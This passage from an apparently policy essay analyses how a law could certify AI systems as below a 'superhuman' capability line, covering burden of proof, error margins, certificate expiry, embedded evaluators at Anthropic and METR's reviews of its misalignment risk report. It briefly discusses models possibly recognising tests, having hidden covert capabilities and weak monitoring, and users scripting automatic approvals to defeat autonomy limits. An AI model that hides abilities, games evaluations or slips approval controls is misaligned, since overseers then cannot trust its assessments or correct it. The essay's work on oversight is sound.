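A developer who has to prove that a system is below the line needs a score at least 11.7 points below it. If a prosecutor instead has to prove that it is above the line, the prosecutor can't assume that the system has 7 points of hidden or future ability. At 99% confidence, one possible reading of "beyond reasonable doubt", the prosecutor needs a score 6.6 points above the line.

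| Rule | When the system is permitted | A system that measures 5 points below the line |
|---|---|---|
| The developer proves it is below | at least 11.7 points below | refused |
| The regulator proves it is above | up to 6.6 points above | permitted |
| Doubt triggers stricter conditions | freely if 11.7 points below, conditionally up to 6.6 above | permitted under conditions |

The two limits are 18.2 points apart, and neither side can prove its case about a system that falls between them. The best systems would take about 14 months to cross this range at the slower growth rate that Anthropic reported, or seven to eight months at the faster one. Throughout that time, the side without the burden of proof would win.

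Barnett and Thiergart propose halting development unless the developer can justify the assumptions behind the tests. For high-risk systems, they want those assumptions to hold with very high probability. Since they think developers can't currently justify many of them, their rule would probably immediately halt development of the most capable systems.

Companies prefer the opposite burden. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the bill, objected that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block an AI system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

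OpenAI has used the third rule voluntarily. In February 2026 it treated a new model as High in cybersecurity capability, a level that calls for extra safeguards under its safety policy, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes similar practice among the forum's members, who may add precautionary safeguards when a model can do tasks that experts expected to be obstacles to serious harm.

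OpenAI could be this cautious because the stricter rule required safeguards but still let it sell the model. If the only stricter rule is prohibition, treating every doubtful system as superhuman has the same effect as putting the burden of proof on the developer. A law needs a middle category to have the benefits of OpenAI's approach. Systems in that category could stay in use on the company's own servers, with limited computing budgets, frequent retests and on-site inspectors. The category would also need a time limit, because a developer that can legally keep using a doubtful system has little reason to pay for tests that could resolve the doubt.

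### When a certificate should expire

The allowance for post-test gains also determines how long a certificate should last. If an unchanged system gains *g* points a year from better software, cheaper computing and new tools, the certificate should expire after

years = (*L* − *S* − *z* × combined error − *E*) / *g*

Suppose *g* is 6 points a year. A system that measured 11.7 points below the line has 4 points left after the other deductions, so its certificate should last 8 months. One that measured 14.7 points below has 7 points left, so its certificate could last 14 months. Companies would then benefit from being well below the line, and officials could spend more time on the systems close to it.

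Anthropic already reassesses its models regularly, publishing a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). But a fixed schedule would miss sudden changes, so some events should end a certificate early. These include further training, a larger computing budget, the release of a stronger model that can write better software for the certified one, and the discovery of a prompting method that raises scores on similar systems. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment even if the model scores below others on ordinary benchmarks.

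A developer will often want to certify an update by showing that it is about as capable as the previous version. This takes little work, but small increases add up. If each update may measure 2 points above its predecessor, six updates can use up the whole margin. The regulator should compare every version with the superhuman line, or at least with the first version certified.

Each retest is also another chance to refuse a lawful system by mistake. A lawful system with a 90% chance of passing each time has only a 66% chance of passing four times in a row. If the system and the tests haven't changed, the regulator can pool the old and new results to reduce random error. Pooling isn't safe if the system may have learned to recognise the tests.

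### Assessors inside the company

An outside tester who sees only a finished model has to guess at the elicitation gap. Someone inside the company can see what its staff get out of the model, how it was trained and how much better the next model looks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an attempt to get this inside view through a pilot assessment of AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

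In September, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Under the arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR staff received nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic can't veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis.

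Amodei compared this to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

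The point about authority is the strongest, and a law could deal with it. The department enforcing a ban could appoint the assessors, pay them from a charge on all developers and make it an offence to obstruct them. Finding enough qualified people with no ties to the industry would be harder, because few people know how to do this work.

Publishing the evidence would let others check both the company and its assessors. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' current claims about risk are too vague to verify or disprove, and that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside scientists to be able to judge whether evaluators like METR have done a good job. The margin rule would reduce this vagueness because a certificate would have to give a number for every term. Someone who thought an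 elicitation gap of 3 points was too small could put in 8 and see whether the system still passed.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

On 20 October, five days after the announcement about access, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined the company's case in its August report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The reviewers had started before the new terms and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions at its request.

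Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

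The review was about dangerous behaviour, so it didn't try to decide whether any model was superhuman. But its reassurance depended on limits to the models' capabilities, which a certificate has to establish. Anthropic's own argument, in its *Risk Report* (2026), depends on such limits too. The report begins its case with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. It also acknowledges that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. Under the margin rule, all three possibilities are reasons for a larger *E* and a wider allowance for forecast error.

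METR also gave no probability for its verdict. If "low" means a 3% chance of being wrong, the verdict would satisfy a regulator who considers a false certification 19 times as bad as a false refusal, but not one who considers it 99 times as bad.

In November, METR published a second review, with much more access, about a threshold closer to the superhuman line. Anthropic treats it as an early warning if the pace of AI progress doubles compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up. Its August report put the speed-up below that level, but with less confidence than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

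METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's index had grown by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny. With that much uncertainty, the estimate would have to be at most about 1.5 to show at 95% confidence that growth hadn't doubled. An estimate of 1.9 therefore wouldn't be enough for a developer who had to prove that growth hadn't doubled, or for a regulator who had to prove that it had.

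The index isn't a direct test of Anthropic's threshold, because it also rises for reasons unrelated to help from AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold.

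Inside access revealed how close the company was to its threshold, which the public wording had obscured, but not which side it was on. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. A regulator should expect the same near the superhuman line. Access can reduce doubt about elicitation, but well-informed people will still sometimes be unable to tell which side of the line a system is on, and the law has to specify what happens then.

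### Useful systems inside the margin

The most serious objection is that a sufficiently cautious margin would ban systems people already rely on. If GPT-6 Astra is roughly at human level, as OpenAI's president suggested it might be, then most leading systems from the previous five to nine months fall within the margin in the example. Many of them would be within the legal limit, but their makers couldn't prove it. Casar said the bill would not ban general-purpose AI, but the certificate rule could come close to doing that.

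The true margin may also be much larger than 11.7 points. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the sevenfold gain that AISI got from a larger token budget alone equals about ten months of progress, or 13 points at 15.5 points a year. The example allowed only 7 points for the elicitation gap and all later gains together, and replacing the 7 with 13 raises the margin to nearly 18 points. Testers could avoid much of this increase by using the larger budget from the start, but the tests would then cost far more. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that nobody can currently show that elicitation is complete, *E* has no defensible upper limit and no leading system can pass.

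Supporters of a ban could reply that a limit has to be somewhere below the danger, and that users can manage with systems that are nine months old. This argument is more persuasive for unreleased systems than for those that hospitals and companies already use in their work. Long public use also provides evidence that a new system lacks. Without such evidence and its own tests, METR (2026) would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6.

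### A lower line

Legislators could protect systems already in use by naming one of them as the limit and banning anything more capable. This limit would probably be lower than the best human performance, but it would be much easier to test against. Testers would run the applicant's system and the named one on the same tasks, with the same tools and budgets, and wouldn't need a human baseline. Much of the elicitation gap and post-test gain would affect both systems equally and cancel out. With errors of 2 points in each score, an applicant would have to measure 4.7 points below the named system at 95% confidence, instead of 11.7 points below a human line.

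The Frontier Model Forum describes comparisons of this kind as common in the industry, but they have weaknesses as legal limits. If the named system has a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed, the law permits every other system to have it too. The gaps also don't fully cancel, since newer models tend to gain more from extra computing. If the applicant's system would gain 2 points more than the named one, the margin rises to 6.7. The named system would also stay in use whether or not it was below human level, so this approach does not certify that it is.

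### Limits on autonomy or generality

Under Aguirre's proposal, a very intelligent system can remain legal if it lacks autonomy or generality. Its maker could keep it in use by requiring a person to approve each action or by restricting it to one field. It could still help a doctor with a diagnosis or write a function for a programmer.

Under a limit on autonomy, users would lose the long unsupervised projects that now make these systems valuable to companies. The limit would also depend on enforcement. A company can require approvals on its own servers, but a customer might write a program that clicks "approve" every time. If the weights are public, anyone can remove the restriction. A limit on autonomy or generality is therefore a condition of use, and inspectors would have to check that companies comply with it.

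### Limits on inputs

Developers can measure compute and pretraining loss with much less error than a system's ability, so a law could limit those two quantities directly, without a margin. Companies would know in advance whether a project was legal, and the law could exempt existing systems by setting a cutoff date.

The uncertainty would then be about where to set the limit. Cautious officials would have to lower a compute limit as fast as efficiency could plausibly improve, and could soon be banning systems well below superhuman level. With an input limit, officials don't have to prove anything about a particular system, but the limit can block just as many useful ones.
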